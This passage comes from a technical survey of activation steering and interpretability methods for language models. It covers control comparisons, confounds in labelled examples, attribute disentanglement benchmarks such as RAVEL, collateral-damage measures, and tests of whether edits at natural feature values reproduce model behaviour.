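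Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran similar comparisons on four models and seven behaviours. CAA vectors substantially outperformed random directions of equal length, directions from scrambled labels and directions matched by $\kappa$. This is broader evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't contradict the *SteerCheck* result. Scrambled directions point against the original as often as along it, so a vector can do much better than their average even when some of them perform as well as it does.

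The *SteerCheck* effect profile covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues computed the cosines only after seeing the results. Other vectors did pass their full test. A vector for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a detoxification vector passed only in DeepSeek. In these experiments, they scrambled the labels by swapping exactly eight of every 16 pairs, which should cancel most of what the pairs have in common and so make the comparison easier to pass. None of these vectors passed a check that allowed for a slight departure from the assumption about swapping.

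### Confounds in the labelled examples

In the examples used to build the sycophancy vector, the preferred answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". A vector that simply made the model say "No" would outperform random directions, and negating it would reverse its effect. Scrambling the pairs couldn't reveal this problem, because swapping the answers in a pair also swaps their first words.

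Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A vector that makes the model more truthful should raise the correct answer's score when the user is wrong and not lower it when the user is right. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four combinations, the vector raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered that score when the user was right. These vectors seem to make the model contradict the user whether or not the user is right.

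Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found the same kind of confusion with multiple-choice letters. They built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors fixed. With the original letters, the vectors moved the score by 4.63 towards the target answer, after subtracting the average effect of random vectors of equal length. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the vectors still moved the score by 3.00 towards the old letter, but moved it 0.33 away from the intended meaning. The effect on the letter was larger than the effect on the meaning under all five reassignments.

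The component of each vector along the directions that most directly change the letters' logits had only 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. On another dataset of social judgements, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. The comparison with random vectors would have looked good whether the vectors mainly followed the meaning or the letter.

### Wrong direction or too small a push

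Comparing edits of equal length can still be informative when their effects differ enough. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 72 cases in which Qwen3-32B answered a question correctly but failed when it was reworded. They moved the final token's activation at layer 54 of 64 halfway back to its value for the original wording, which restored the correct answer in 51.4% of cases. Random updates of the same length did so in 2.78% of cases, and random updates perpendicular to the correction did so in 1.56%. The two controls gave similar results because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

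The correction uses the activation for the original wording, so it is halfway to a full replacement at a late layer. The experiment shows that direction matters there, but not that different questions share a direction. Hu and colleagues later ran a stricter comparison on the output of one attention layer. To test whether the correction merely carried the right answer's letter, they applied corrections from other questions with the same letter. The question's own correction fixed 16 of 37 failures, while the borrowed ones worked in 10 of 148 attempts and random ones in none of 148, so the letter explains little of the effect.

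An edit can fail because its direction is wrong or because it is too small. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in visual world models, which predict the next frames of a game or simulation from earlier frames and the player's actions. Their reference edit replaces the full activation with the one the model computes from the real frame. They compared it with edits from several methods that learn from training data and can't use the real frame at test time. One was a variant of low-rank representation finetuning (LoReFT), which learns to change activations within a small subspace.

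They then rescaled each edit to the other's length while keeping its direction. The table gives the improvement in the next eight predictions, in percentage points.

| World model and task | Learned edit | Reference direction at learned size | Learned direction at reference size | Reference edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM, Crafter | −0.60 | +3.43 | −0.05 | +3.62 |
| DIAMOND, Crafter | +0.24 | +0.48 | −3.39 | +10.76 |
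| DreamerV3, Cartpole | +3.46 | +1.18 | +3.20 | +0.92 |

In STORM, the reference direction helps at both sizes and the learned direction helps at neither, so the learned direction is wrong. In DIAMOND, the learned edit is only about a fifth as long as the reference, and at that size even the reference direction barely helps, which suggests the learned edit is too small. Its direction is also wrong, because lengthening the edit does harm. Yao and colleagues attribute the weak result of a closely related LoReFT edit on the same task to its size, based only on shrinking the reference edit. The table shows that this test alone can miss a wrong direction.

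In DreamerV3, the learned edit beats full replacement at either size, so full replacement is a useful reference for what an edit could achieve but not an upper limit.

### Prompts and simple baselines

Someone who wants to control a model also needs to know whether an edit works better than asking for the same result in a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for getting two Gemma 2 models to include a given concept in their answers, across 500 concepts. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

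Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each method and concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, so they did not match strengths across edits. Prompting, which has no edit strength to match, scored 0.89 on average, and LoReFT scored 0.74. The best steering method scored 0.54. This was ReFT-r1, a new method that learns a single direction for both detecting and adding a concept. Ordinary steering vectors scored 0.24 and SAE features 0.17.

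Some of the SAEs' poor performance came from the choice of features. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels they used often describe single words and miss broader concepts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pointed out that a feature can respond to a concept in the input without promoting it in the output. They amplified each feature once on a neutral prompt and kept only those that made their associated words more likely. On two layers of the 9-billion-parameter model, SAE scores rose from 0.19 and 0.14 in *AxBench* to 0.55 and 0.47. Prompts scored about 1.07.

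The filter accounts for only part of that improvement. Without it, Arad and colleagues got 0.29 and 0.39 with their own way of applying the features. The filter also drops concepts whose features fail it, whereas the published scores for the other methods cover all 500 concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled features using the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned each feature's strength separately. Their features scored close to the published result for LoRA, a common finetuning method, but below prompts. Later work has therefore refuted much of the case against SAEs as steering tools, though prompting still scores higher.

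When a prompt outperforms an activation edit, we learn little about whether the edit's direction represents a concept. Gemma was trained to follow instructions, and an instruction can change activations at every layer and at many tokens, so it is hardly a minimal change. An edit that outperforms a prompt is useful, but its direction may still not represent the concept.

### What each comparison rules out

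| If the edit clearly beats ... | its effect isn't just due to ... | but it could still come from ... |
|---|---|---|
| no edit | the model's ordinary behaviour | disturbing the model in any direction |
| random directions | disturbance in general | pushing along directions in which activations vary a lot |
| directions from the dominant subspace | large natural variation | the example texts and the averaging procedure |
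| directions from scrambled labels | the texts and the procedure | anything that always accompanied the label, such as a letter or the word "No" |
| its exact negation, with an opposite effect | disturbance that ignores the sign | the same confounds, which also reverse |
| a plain prompt | control that an instruction provides anyway | a direction that represents something else |

Comparing an edit with random directions or scrambled-label directions is informative only when all the edits have equal strength. If a scrambled-label direction outperforms the tested direction, the result is hard to interpret without the cosine between the two. An edit that acts through a hidden pathway could outperform the controls in every comparison in the table, because these comparisons only test whether a direction has an unusual effect on the output.

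## Changing one attribute while leaving the others alone

A steering vector could outperform every control in the previous section and still change things it wasn't meant to change, because those controls compare effects on the intended behaviour. Matching edits by their effect on unrelated prompts limits the total disturbance but doesn't show which attributes changed. A more direct way to test whether an attribute is separable is to edit it and then query the model about the others. Disentanglement here means the degree to which an edit can change one attribute of an activation without changing the rest.

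### Cause and isolation

In *RAVEL* (2024), Huang, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark for testing whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves the others alone, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude. The edit replaces part of the residual stream at the last token of the city's name with activations from a text about another city, such as "Tokyo is a large city".

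Suppose the original city is Paris and the edit should change only the country.

| Prompt | No edit | Everything transferred | Ideal country edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is a city in the country of | France | Japan | Japan |
| People in Paris speak | French | Japanese | French |
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Asia | Europe |

The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the donor's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which the model still gives the original value, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two.

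Several of the methods that Huang and colleagues compared build on distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a set of perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix $W$, and patches only the part of the activation that lies in their span:

$$h' = h_s + W^\top W\,(h_t - h_s)$$

Here $h_s$ is the original activation and $h_t$ the donor's. Training adjusts $W$ until the model gives the donor's value for the target attribute, and ignores the other attributes. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, MDAS, which also penalises changes to the $m$ other attributes:

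$$L = L_{\text{cause}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{\text{iso},\,j}$$

On cities that were not in the training data, DAS changed the country 83.8% of the time but left the other attributes alone only 30.1% of the time. MDAS changed the country less often, 65.6% of the time, but left the other attributes alone 82.7% of the time.

The table gives the averages over all six city attributes in Llama2-7B. The harmonic mean in the last column is not part of the benchmark.

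| Method | What it patches | Isolation | Cause | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | directions of high variance that help a classifier | 35.2 | 42.2 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| SAE | SAE features that help a classifier | 81.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 | 36.8 |
| DBM | single coordinates chosen by a learned mask | 52.6 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| DAS | a learned subspace | 51.3 | 73.0 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
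| MDAS | a learned subspace, trained for isolation too | 89.8 | 57.1 | 73.4 | 69.8 |

An edit that does nothing still scores about 50% on the ordinary mean, because its isolation is near-perfect and its cause score is near zero. Over all five kinds of entity, full replacement averaged 40.5%, SAE features 48.6% and MDAS 60.1%, so the SAE result is roughly what one would get by not editing at all. For the language of a city, the SAE edit had an isolation score of 91.8% and a cause score of 5.0%. The harmonic mean is zero for an edit that never changes the target, and by that measure PCA scores slightly higher than the SAE.

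Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measured this floor. They used the version of the test in *MIB*, which covers only a city's continent, country and language, and asks about the target attribute in half of the prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, patching a random subspace scored 61 for continent, 50 for country and 55 for language, averaged over layers. In the same order, full replacement scored 48, 49 and 45, and DAS scored 75, 57 and 62. The random score is probably higher for continent because two cities often share one. For country, DAS is only 7 points ahead of an edit that does almost nothing, though the gap is 16 points at the best layers.

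Other methods have since raised the scores. *HyperDAS* (2025), which uses a second network to choose where and what to patch, outperformed MDAS on Llama3-8B with about 2.4 times the training compute. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes features based on local regions of activation space. These beat PCA and SAE features by 3 to 16 points without supervised training of the features themselves. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, nonlinear extensions of DAS scored 84, 70 and 72 on Llama-3.1, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for DAS. The organisers warned that very flexible methods can find variables that the model doesn't have, so I would not interpret these gains of 9 to 12 points as better disentanglement without further controls.

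### When the donor makes a size penalty unnecessary

Full replacement does badly here because of the donors. Suppose it transfers every attribute, and the donor shares each off-target attribute with the original with probability $q$. Then the cause score is 1, the isolation score is $q$, and the overall score is

$$\frac{1+q}{2}.$$

In Makelov and colleagues' test, the donor differs only in the attribute to change, so $q = 1$ and overwriting can be detected only from the removed weight. Paris and Tokyo share none of the attributes in the example, so $q = 0$ and full replacement scores no higher than an edit that does nothing. This comparison doesn't use a norm. The actual scores are even lower because replacing one token's activation doesn't always transfer the target attribute.

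In the multiple-choice task in *MIB*, full replacement works better for changing the answer letter than for changing only the answer's position. The donor question can differ from the original in the position of its correct option, the letters for its options, or both. When the edit is meant to change the answer letter, the correct output is the donor's answer, and full replacement scored 100% at the best layer in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. When the edit is meant to change only the position, the correct output is the letter that the original question has at the position of the donor's answer, and full replacement reached only 77% in Gemma-2 and 68% in Llama-3.1.

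Huang and colleagues trained DBM, which learns a mask over coordinates. When they trained it only to change the target, it worked best with a penalty on the number of coordinates. When they also trained it for isolation, it generally worked better without that penalty. They explain that training for isolation already discourages large masks.

An edit doesn't have to be tiny to isolate an attribute well. MDAS could score well with a subspace of about 4% of the dimensions, but larger subspaces, such as 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions, worked better for most attributes.

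### Attributes that no prompt asks about

This argument has a gap. The three-attribute version of the test contains no prompts about timezone, latitude or longitude. Let $P$ project onto the directions that the model uses for continent and language, and consider the edit

$$h' = h_t + P\,(h_s - h_t).$$

The edit takes Tokyo's whole activation and puts back only the continent and language of Paris. If those two attributes are separable from the country, the cause and isolation scores can both be perfect. But if $P$ covers 100 of 4,096 dimensions, the edit has replaced the other 3,996 with Tokyo's, bringing in its timezone, its coordinates and anything else they encode about the city. Prompts about the three missing attributes would reveal these changes, but someone could construct another edit that preserves all six and still replaces the city's population or river.

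So using a donor that differs in many ways penalises overwriting only for the attributes that the prompts cover. Protecting the others still requires a limit on the size of the edit, which has the advantage of working without a list of them.

Testing an edit against more attributes gives better evidence that it changes only one. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains an edit to change a city's language while leaving all five other attributes alone. A stronger check would be to train an edit to preserve some attributes and test whether it also preserves the others. RAVEL holds out cities and prompt templates for testing, but not attributes. Results from plain DAS, which isn't trained to preserve other attributes, are not encouraging, because its edit for any city attribute also changed the continent and timezone. Part of the link between continent and timezone is superficial, because timezone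 answers often start with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai".

Isolation can also penalise a correct edit. In the example, the ideal country edit describes a Japanese city that is still in Europe and where people still speak French. But if the model infers a city's language from its country, correctly changing the country representation should also change the language. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. Such a dependence may explain the trouble with country and language. It is harder to explain the trouble with latitude and longitude that way, since a city's longitude can't be inferred well from its latitude, so shared directions seem more likely there.

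### Features that look separate but have shared effects

Looking at which features go with which attributes would be a more convenient check of disentanglement than editing activations. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

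The correlational measures looked good. Most features helped predict only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features. The main defect was that each concept was spread over many features, so classifiers kept improving until they had about ten. The researchers therefore expected that an edit to one feature might be too weak but would rarely affect the wrong concept.

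They then took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest training value. Probes at the last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. If $S_{ij}$ is the change in value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$, the two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|},$$

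where $j$ runs over the values of the other concepts. Selectivity is high if the feature affects little besides its own concept. Independence is high if features for other concepts have little effect on this one. Both can exceed 1.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 and average independence from 0.23 to 0.76, depending on the SAE, the model and how strongly the concepts correlated in the training data. At a selectivity of 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. The four concepts have eleven values between them, so each sum has seven to nine terms, and a typical unintended change is about half as large as the intended one. That is still large for features that had looked almost perfectly separate. Measuring more concepts would lower the score of the same edit.

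Mueller and colleagues found almost no interaction between the features. Steering two features together had nearly the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Effects can add up this way even when the features aren't selective. Suppose a tense feature lowers the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and a sentiment feature raises them by 5. If steering both raises them by 3, the effects are perfectly additive, but the tense feature still isn't selective because it changes sentiment.

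Some of the spillover may come from pushing features to five times their natural maximum. The choice of features matters too, as it did in Arad and colleagues' steering experiments. Neither problem showed up in the correlational scores, so those scores still can't replace testing the edits directly.

### Success and coherence

For open-ended writing, nobody can list all the attributes that should stay the same, so Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured the text's overall coherence instead. They tried to make four models mention topics such as yoga or coffee when continuing 210 open-ended prompts. The intervention success rate is the share of continuations that contain the topic word. Another language model rated each continuation's coherence, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and its ratings correlated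 with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94. Plotting coherence against success rate as the edit gets stronger shows the trade-off between the two.

On these simple topics, two "lens" methods had the best trade-offs between success and coherence among the activation edits. The logit lens multiplies a middle-layer activation by the matrix the model's last layer uses to score tokens, so each token in the vocabulary has its own feature. The tuned lens applies a learned correction first. Bhalla and colleagues added approximate inverses to edit these features. When coherence stayed within one point of that of unedited text, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. SAEs, probes and steering vectors had worse trade-offs and needed larger edits relative to the activation's length. Prompting did better than all of these activation edits.

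When comparing methods, the size of an edit did not reliably predict how much it damaged the output. In the published examples from Gemma-2-2B, a logit-lens edit with a relative size of 0.7 made the model repeat "Yoga" and scored 3 for coherence, while a larger SAE edit, with a relative size of 0.9, scored 6. These are single outputs from different prompts, but reconstruction error could plausibly explain the mismatch, since it is part of every SAE edit and adds to the edit's size without steering towards anything.

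But a good trade-off is weak evidence about representation. A lens feature for "yoga" is by construction a direction that makes the word "yoga" more likely. The SAE edits were nearly perpendicular to the lens edits even when both worked, so success with coherent text doesn't identify a unique direction. Coherence also doesn't detect orderly side effects, since an edit that made the model place every city in Japan could leave the text fluent.

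### Choosing the edit with the least collateral damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, account for side effects when choosing an edit. Their method, COAST, scales the activation $h$ and the steering direction $d$ to length one. It then fixes the angle between the new activation $x$ and $d$, and searches for the $x$ that disturbs other features least.

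If $f$ is the direction of some other feature, the edit changes the activation's component along it by $f^\top(x-h)$. Averaging the square of this change over all such features gives the collateral damage:

$$\min_x\; (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x\| = 1,\;\; d^\top x = \alpha$$

In principle, $\Sigma$ is the average of $ff^\top$ over the other features. Since there is no complete list of them, Nguyen and colleagues use the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text, which gives more weight to features that are often or strongly active. If all directions carry the same penalty, the solution is the smallest Euclidean edit, which rotates $h$ straight towards $d$. Otherwise the best edit can be longer. An example is $h = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $d = (0,0,1)$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, with penalties of 100, 1 and 1 on the three axes.

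| Edit | New activation | Length of the change | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight rotation | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | 0.89 | 6.5 |
| least damage | (0.58, 0.16, 0.80) | 1.02 | 1.1 |

The second edit is 14% longer but does a sixth of the damage, because it hardly moves along the costly first axis.

COAST improved only slightly on straight rotation when Nguyen and colleagues compared the two on four models, averaging over steering strengths. Its success rate was between 0.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher than straight rotation's, and accuracy on unrelated tasks differed by at most about 0.3 points. Both methods keep the activation's length fixed, which probably explains most of COAST's much larger advantage over adding a vector.

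The researchers also report correlations stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and lower accuracy on all six task sets in Qwen2.5-14B. But the points in these plots are edits at different strengths. Any measure that grows with strength, including unweighted length, would probably correlate with accuracy too, so these correlations don't show that the weighting helps.

### Side effects as an alternative to size

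An edit's side effects are a better criterion than its size for judging whether an attribute is separable, because an attribute is separable if an edit can change it without changing the others. Size is only a proxy, and it ranks edits in the wrong order in both the COAST example and the yoga outputs. The case for using side effects is strongest with a test like RAVEL's, which has donors that differ in many attributes and prompts that test each one. It is weaker when a single number such as coherence measures the side effects, and weakest for attributes that no one has thought to test. There I would use the isolation score but also limit the edit's size relative to the natural difference between the original and the donor.

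Side effects are a much poorer guide to whether the model uses the edited part. Unlike the variance-scaled distance, COAST's weighting penalises changes along directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot, because many features may lie there. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, the edit $(5,0)$ was smaller than $(0,5)$ by the variance-scaled distance, but by COAST's weighting it does a hundred times as much collateral damage. Minimising side effects in this way therefore favours directions that the model barely uses on ordinary text, and an edit through a hidden pathway could have the smallest measured side effects.

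## Edits that use only values the model produces itself

To test whether a model uses the edited part of an activation, researchers can restrict edits to values that the model produces itself. The natural range of a feature or direction is the range of values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs. If a feature's strength lies between 0 and 30 on every real sentence, the model's behaviour at a strength of 120 may reveal little about how it uses the feature on real sentences.

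Steering often goes far beyond this range. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which steered the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with SAE features, reports that interesting results typically required values outside the observed range. The experiments mostly used values up to ten times a feature's maximum, and the model typically produced nonsense at about a hundred times the maximum. The paper suggests that large values are needed because several related features tend to be active together on real text, so editing only one of them requires exaggerating it.

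*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends using natural values alongside the equal-strength comparisons described earlier, because the two methods rule out different alternative explanations.

### A feature for unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for SAE features that distinguish entities a model can recall facts about from entities it can't. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They chose the features whose activity best separated the two groups across all four entity types. For example, the known-entity feature is active on the real film "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature is active on the invented "20 Angry Men".

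When steered with the unknown-entity feature, the chat version of the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The steering vector was about twice as long as the activation it was added to.

Che and Li repeated this in October 2026 with 400 questions. They counted a response as an abstention if it gave no answer and instead expressed uncertainty, declined, or disputed that the entity existed. Steering raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0% and pushed the feature's value to about 118. On a comparable set of questions, the unedited value had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7.

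They then used that second set of 400 questions to compare a natural value with an extreme one, editing only the last token of the entity's name.

| Value of the feature | Abstention | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% | |
| 15.5, near the natural 95th percentile | 38.5% | +1.5 (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% | +12.0 |

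The same extreme value produced only 12 points here, so it can't alone explain the 46-point jump from steering. Most of the remainder probably comes from the published method's edits to every later token of the prompt. The natural value's 1.5 points should therefore be compared with 12, not 46.

The gap between 1.5 and 12 may only reflect the different sizes of the edits. The natural target moves the typical value by about 11 units and the extreme target by about 112. If abstention rose in proportion to the size of the change, the natural target would add about 1.1 points, which is well within the interval. So the data fit a weak effect that is equally strong inside and outside the natural range. They show that the feature's ordinary variation at this token has little influence on abstention, but not that extreme values trigger a computation the model otherwise never performs.

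Che and Li also checked that natural values can have a large effect in this model. They fitted a direction to prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting the activation's component along this direction to its average for refusals raised the refusal rate by 29 points on 100 new prompts.

### Installation, removal and rescue

A researcher can make four claims about a feature, and Che and Li propose a separate standard of evidence for each.

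| Claim | Meaning | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| association | the feature's value goes with the concept | the link holds on new inputs |
| control | editing the feature changes the behaviour | the effect, with the value reached and the natural range |
| sufficiency | natural values of the feature reproduce the behaviour | the fraction of the natural difference that installation transfers |
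| use | the model's own computation depends on the feature | the fraction that removal eliminates or rescue restores |

The tests for sufficiency and use need pairs of inputs. Let $c_1$ be an input on which the behaviour is strong and $c_0$ a matched input on which it is weak, and let $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ be the feature's natural values on them. Write $B_{ij}$ for the behaviour on $c_i$ with the feature set to $Z_j$, averaged over all pairs, so that $B_{11}$ and $B_{00}$ are the unedited averages. The natural difference to explain is

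$$\Delta = B_{11} - B_{00}.$$

Installation copies $Z_1$ into the weak input, and removal copies $Z_0$ into the strong one:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B_{01} - B_{00}}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{B_{11} - B_{10}}{\Delta}$$

Downstream rescue starts by editing the strong input at an earlier point in the network, which changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researcher leaves that edit in place and restores the feature to $Z_1$ further on. If $B_U$ is the average behaviour after the earlier edit and $B_{U+R}$ the average after the restoration, then

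$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{B_{U+R} - B_U}{B_{11} - B_U}.$$

Che and Li take the larger of $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ and $\rho_{\text{rescue}}$ as the strength of use, because either one can miss it.

They applied all three tests to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The strong input is a singular subject such as "The nurse", the weak input is its plural, "The nurses", and the behaviour is the logit of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb. The edit covers 147 SAE features that Marks and colleagues annotated in 2025 as mediating agreement. They averaged the results over 232 pairs built from nouns not used in the annotation.

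| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| plural subject, unedited | −3.21 |
| plural subject with the singular's feature values | +3.71 |
| singular subject, unedited | +4.10 |
| singular subject with the plural's feature values | −2.85 |
| singular subject, earlier edit only | +2.89 |
| singular subject, earlier edit and features restored | +3.95 |

The natural difference is 7.32. Installation moves the plural input up by 6.93, which is 94.6% of that difference, and removal eliminates 95.1% of it. Rescue reverses 87.7% of the drop from 4.10 to 2.89. That drop is a sixth of the natural difference, so the rescue figure covers a smaller part of the behaviour than the other two.

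### One feature against 147

The published entity features did much worse on the same tests. In two models, Che and Li also tested a single direction, the average activation on unknown entities minus the average on known ones.

| What they edited | Model | Installed | Removed | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 agreement features | Pythia-70M | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 |
| unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.122 | 0.073 | not run |
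| known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 | 0.195 | not run |
| known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The Gemma edits used 148 questions about unknown entities, matched with similar questions about known ones. The model abstained on 86 of the unknown-entity questions and 45 of the known-entity questions, a gap of 41. Installing the unknown-entity feature's values added a net 5 abstentions, or 0.12 of the gap. The 95% interval for this fraction runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature might account for none of the gap or as much as a third of it.

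Any score that penalises each edited feature would favour the single-feature edit, yet the 147-feature edit reproduced the behaviour far better. The Llama direction, however, is one-dimensional and still installed 0.89. The number of edits therefore did not indicate which explanation was better.

This comparison of edit counts is uncontrolled because the models, the behaviours and the reasons for choosing the features all differ. Ferrando and colleagues chose features whose activity matched a concept, while Marks and colleagues annotated theirs for their role in producing the right verb. Features chosen for their causal role would probably have done better in the entity test too.

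Restricting an edit to natural values also doesn't prevent overwriting, because full replacement inserts only natural values. The agreement edit acts on the output of all six of the model's layers, including the last, and each donor differs from the original only in number, so the scores would be just as good if the 147 features made up most of the activation. Che and Li compared these features with random sets of the same size whose features are active about as often. Editing the random sets changed the logit difference by only 0.28 to 0.65, although editing the agreement features changed the activation only about twice as much. So the edit's success depends on which features they edited, and the size of the change explains little of it.

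The clearest result against an entity feature comes from a test with nicknames. The chat model answers questions about "Battlefield Play4Free" better than the same questions about "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and increased the value of the known-entity feature. Copying the whole activation from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. The activation at that layer and token therefore contained the relevant information, but the feature did not.

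### How to write a value into the model

There are several ways to set a feature to 15.5. An SAE reads a feature with its encoder and writes it with its decoder, and the two generally use different directions. The decoder update moves the activation along the feature vectors by the requested change in strength. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to the activation that makes the encoder read exactly the requested values.

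Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the encoder reads a feature from the first, and the feature vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. To raise the feature by 3, the decoder update adds $(1.8, 2.4)$, but the encoder's reading rises by only 1.8. An encoder-constrained update could add $(3, 0)$, which raises the reading by 3 but leaves the second number unchanged. Later layers take the activation as input, not the encoder's output, so if they use only the second number, only the decoder update affects them.

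For the agreement features, the encoder-constrained update matched the requested values almost perfectly, while the decoder update missed them by 0.21 on average for the worst pair during installation. The decoder update still reproduced the behaviour better.

| Update | Installed | Removed | Rescued | Pairs with the right verb | Average error in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decoder | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 | 229 of 232 | 0.60 |
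| encoder-constrained | 0.799 | 0.981 | 0.560 | 230 of 232 | 1.48 |

Counting only how often the right verb wins would hide the difference.

Moving the activation one unit along the unknown-entity feature's vector raises the encoder's reading by only 0.28. Che and Li therefore moved it about 3.5 times as far as the plain decoder update would, so that the encoder's reading reached the natural value. This means the weak result is not due to too small an edit.

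### Editing a state that the model keeps updating

The tests so far compare an edited run with one fixed target. A harder test is to change a value partway through a calculation and check whether the rest of the calculation continues from the new value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, set up a task where they knew the right continuation.

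They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Each of the eight states has a visible part and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, and the hidden bit also depends on their order. A move $m$ changes the state from $s$ to $m \cdot s$. They used two sets of rules for combining moves, the groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$.

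The edit acts at layer 12, on the token where the model has just written the hidden bit. It leaves the written text alone and changes the activation to fit a state $\tilde s$ that has the same visible part and the opposite bit:

$$h' = h + \Pi\left(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\right)$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average activation in state $s$, and $\Pi$ projects onto a subspace of 16 dimensions out of 3,584. The edit is therefore no larger than the difference between the two averages.

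Shih and colleagues scored only cases in which $m \cdot s$ and $m \cdot \tilde s$ have different hidden bits. After the edit, the model wrote the bit that follows from the edited state 80% of the time under the $Q_8$ rules and 91% under $D_8$. Edits with the same number of dimensions in random subspaces, or in directions perpendicular to the chosen subspace, produced that bit about 2% of the time. Replacing the whole activation worked no better than the 16-dimensional edit. One dimension was enough for $Q_8$ and two for $D_8$.

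An edit that merely pushed the model towards one answer could score well on some of these cases, so they ran two more controls. In the first, they kept the edited state but changed the next move. The answer that fit the actual move was more common than the alternative by 57 points for $Q_8$ and 68 for $D_8$. In the second, they copied in an activation from a real sequence that had continued differently. The model's answer fit the current move 80% of the time for $Q_8$ and 90% for $D_8$, and fit the copied sequence's continuation the rest of the time.

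This is much stronger evidence of use than a flipped answer, because the correct result of the same edit depends on what comes next. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, with 93% and 94% agreement. Models trained only on final answers stayed near chance after the same edit, although a simple classifier could read the hidden bit from their activations just as easily.

The setting was favourable because training had taught the model to write its state at a known token, so the experiment mostly shows what a successful test looks like. It also shows that the success rate is weak evidence about the kind of edit. A steering vector for the $Q_8$ task, built from the outputs of five attention heads, produced the intended next state 64% of the time, even though it was more than twice as long as the state edit and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace.

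### Function vectors at natural size

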